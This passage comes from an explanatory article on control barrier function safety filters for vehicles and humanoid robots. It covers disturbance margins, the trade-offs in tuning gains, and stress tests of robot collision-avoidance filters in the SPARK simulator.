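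Xu and colleagues simulated a car with adaptive cruise control that should stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead. The controller didn't know the slope of the road, which varied by up to 10%. With a gain of 5, the formula limits the shortfall in following distance to 0.353 metres, and the shortfall in the simulation came very close to this limit. With a gain of 1, the limit would be 1.77 metres. A higher gain brings the car back to the required distance faster but requires harder braking.

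*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves a similar result for timing. An expanded set stays invariant if the error from holding commands between updates is small enough.

### What a safety margin costs

Designers can keep the original safe set by tightening the inequality to allow for the worst disturbance. In the planar example with half a metre of clearance and a gain of 1, allowing for gusts of 0.2 metres per second lowers the approach speed limit from 0.5 to 0.3 metres per second. The filter then permits 69% of the velocity disc instead of 80%. In still air, the robot can't get closer than 20 centimetres to the obstacle, even if its task requires it to.

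The next table gives the limits for other errors, again from simple calculations for this example.

| Error the filter allows for | Condition | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | w ≤ d | 0.50 m/s |
| Gusts of up to 0.2 m/s | w + 0.2 ≤ d | 0.30 m/s |
| Distance overestimated by up to 0.1 m | w ≤ d − 0.1 | 0.40 m/s |
| Command held for 0.1 s | w ≤ d − 0.1w | 0.45 m/s |
| All three | w + 0.2 ≤ d − 0.1 − 0.1(w + 0.2) | 0.16 m/s |

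Here d is the measured distance. With all three margins, the robot may approach at only a third of the original speed.

Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, tested such margins on a full-size truck following a vehicle that braked hard. With an ordinary barrier filter, the truck consistently violated its distance limit because its actual acceleration lagged behind the commanded acceleration, differing from it by up to about 4 metres per second squared.

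The team then tried nine settings of a filter with an added margin, with three runs each. Five settings kept the truck within the limit. The most cautious left at least 22 metres to spare but doubled the truck's normal following distance from 25 to about 50 metres. Two other settings added only 4.7 metres to the following distance. One used a constant margin, and its proof limited any violation only to 202.5 metres, which is useless as a guarantee. The other used a margin that grew as the truck approached the limit, and its proof limited any violation to 4.4 metres. The truck stayed within the limit with both settings, but every run used the same recorded braking manoeuvre.

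### A budget for disturbances

LEAP-CBF, described earlier, replaces the limit on the disturbance at each moment with a limit on the total disturbance. One version of the filter also subtracts the disturbances that have already occurred from that total. Suppose the limit for the robot at the wall is 0.5 metres per second and a push has already added 0.3 to its speed. The filter then only has to leave enough room for further pushes to add another 0.2.

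This requires the robot to measure the disturbances as they happen, so So and colleagues tested a simpler version. It uses the learned function as an ordinary barrier and switches to the fallback policy when the disturbance needed for failure drops to the full budget. They compared it with hand-designed barriers and learned Hamilton-Jacobi filters on three simulated tasks:

- A car with noisy steering had to reach a goal behind an obstacle. Among the settings that kept at least 95% of runs safe, LEAP-CBF reached the goal fastest as the noise increased.
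- A robot had to cross a crowd of five faster robots, which an adversary could briefly push towards it. LEAP-CBF offered the best trade-off between avoiding collisions and reaching the finish line. Hamilton-Jacobi filters that assumed small disturbances gave too little protection, while those that assumed large ones prevented progress.
- Six robots had to swap places although their motors responded late, a delay that was absent from training. LEAP-CBF again had the best trade-off between safety and reaching the goals as the delay grew.

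In a hardware test, a four-legged Go2 robot had 30 seconds to follow four waypoints while a small drone randomly turned towards it. With LEAP-CBF, the Go2 had the highest safety rate and finished closest to the last waypoint.

These results support using a cumulative budget, but they don't verify the guarantee, because So and colleagues haven't proved that their training method finds the exact function. The steering noise, like steady wind, would also exceed any fixed budget on a long enough run.

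### Correcting too little or too much

Engineers who add margins must still choose the filter's settings. According to *When are safety filters safe?* (2025), higher gains make the barrier constraint less restrictive but more short-sighted. A filter may act too late if it requires too little correction, or exceed what the motors can deliver if it requires too much.

Both problems can occur in the wall example. Suppose the robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared, but the floor slopes and accelerates it towards the wall by up to 0.5 metres per second squared. As on the wet floor in the first section, an emergency-stop filter that ignores this may brake too late. At the full 0.5, a robot approaching at 2 metres per second would then hit the wall at 1 metre per second.

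If the designers add the slope to the barrier inequality but keep the same safe set, the filter requires a deceleration of 2.5 at the edge, which the brakes can't deliver. The designers also have to shrink the safe set so that the robot has 1.33 metres to stop. The filter then requires a deceleration of exactly 2 at the edge.

*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) gives the example of an aircraft whose control surfaces are already close to their limits when the filter has to move them. With one barrier inequality and a separate limit for each actuator, engineers can check whether a permitted action exists by setting every actuator to the limit that raises h the most. If the inequality still fails, the aircraft lacks the control power to satisfy it. If the inequality holds but the solver finds no solution, the fault is in the solver.

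Another approach lets the filter adjust the gain. Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions*, multiply α(h) by a number ω that the filter chooses together with the action. Designers can add a penalty that keeps ω close to a preferred value. *Optimal Decay Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that, inside the safe set, any action satisfies the inequality if ω is large enough. On the edge of the set, h is zero, so ω has no effect. On the sloping floor, the filter would therefore still require a deceleration of 2.5 when h is zero.

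#### Tuning a humanoid's filter

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, tested these settings on a 1.8-metre humanoid. In simulation, its hands followed circular paths that would make them hit its torso, and every body part was 20% heavier than in the controller's model. An ordinary barrier filter left about half of the collisions at every gain tested from 1 to 50 per second.

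Lee and colleagues then added a margin proportional to 1/ε, so a smaller ε makes the filter more conservative. With ε = 10, the robot had no collisions at gains up to 30. At gains of 35 and above, the commands near the edge jittered so severely that collisions returned. Larger values of ε also led to more collisions because the margin was too small to cover the model error.

The physical robot weighed 102 kilograms, 6 more than in its model. An operator repeatedly steered its hand towards a box. With ε = 30, the hand stayed outside the box's safety zone in all four attempts. With ε = 50, which made the margin 40% smaller, it entered the zone in all three attempts, by up to 8 centimetres. The filter represented the box and the hand as spheres, and the box's sphere was larger than the box, so this overlap doesn't necessarily mean they touched.

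### Stress tests in the SPARK simulator

*SPARK* (2025) presents a toolkit for testing safety filters on humanoid robots. Ghosh, Sowa and Zhang (2026) used it in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* to study crowding and noisy or delayed distance measurements. In their tests, a simulated Unitree G1 had to move its hands to goals among stationary obstacles.

The first comparison covered six filters, each run three times for 5,000 steps without added disturbances. The filters included a barrier filter, the safe set algorithm and two older methods. A *potential field* pushes the robot away from nearby obstacles, and a *sliding mode* filter pushes it back when it approaches the edge of the safe set. The sliding mode filter had the fewest time steps in collision. The potential field had the most, but brought the hand closest to its goal.

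The crowding test varied the number of obstacles. Each cell gives the number of time steps in collision, followed by the hand's average distance from its goal.

| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter | 0 / 4.6 cm | 35 / 6.0 cm | 106 / 9.1 cm |
| Potential field | 0 / 6.2 cm | 258 / 7.9 cm | 646 / 14.3 cm |
| Sliding mode | 0 / 4.8 cm | 168 / 5.0 cm | 96 / 6.8 cm |
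| Sublevel safe set | 0 / 4.7 cm | 164 / 5.8 cm | 136 / 9.3 cm |
| Safe set algorithm | 166 / 4.7 cm | 314 / 5.0 cm | 294 / 7.4 cm |

Every filter allowed collisions when there were 15 or more obstacles, even though the distance measurements in this test were not corrupted. One possible reason is that no permitted action remained, since some runs repeatedly produced the message "No Solution". Ghosh and colleagues didn't count how often this happened, so the table doesn't show how many collisions were due to infeasible programs.

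Three of the five filters had fewer steps in collision when there were 30 obstacles than when there were 15. The potential field had come closest to the goal in the first comparison, but in this one it was farthest from it at every obstacle count. Both results suggest that the details of individual runs, such as where the obstacles were, had a large effect.

In the sensing tests, Ghosh and colleagues changed only the distances the filter received, not the simulated world. They added random errors with a standard deviation of 2 to 10 centimetres, or delayed the distances by up to 10 simulation steps. With low and medium noise, the potential field had many more collisions and larger goal errors, while the barrier filter and the sublevel safe set algorithm changed little. With delays, however, the potential field had the fewest collisions, and the safe set algorithm had the most at the longest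 delay.

The study is a preprint that covers one benchmark task with few runs, so it is weak evidence for ranking the filters. It does show that a good score in an undisturbed simulation is a poor predictor of how well a filter works with crowding or bad measurements.

*Not an Accident* (2026) reports that ordinary task requests can lead a humanoid into states where its filter no longer prevents a collision, even without unusual crowding or a sensor fault.
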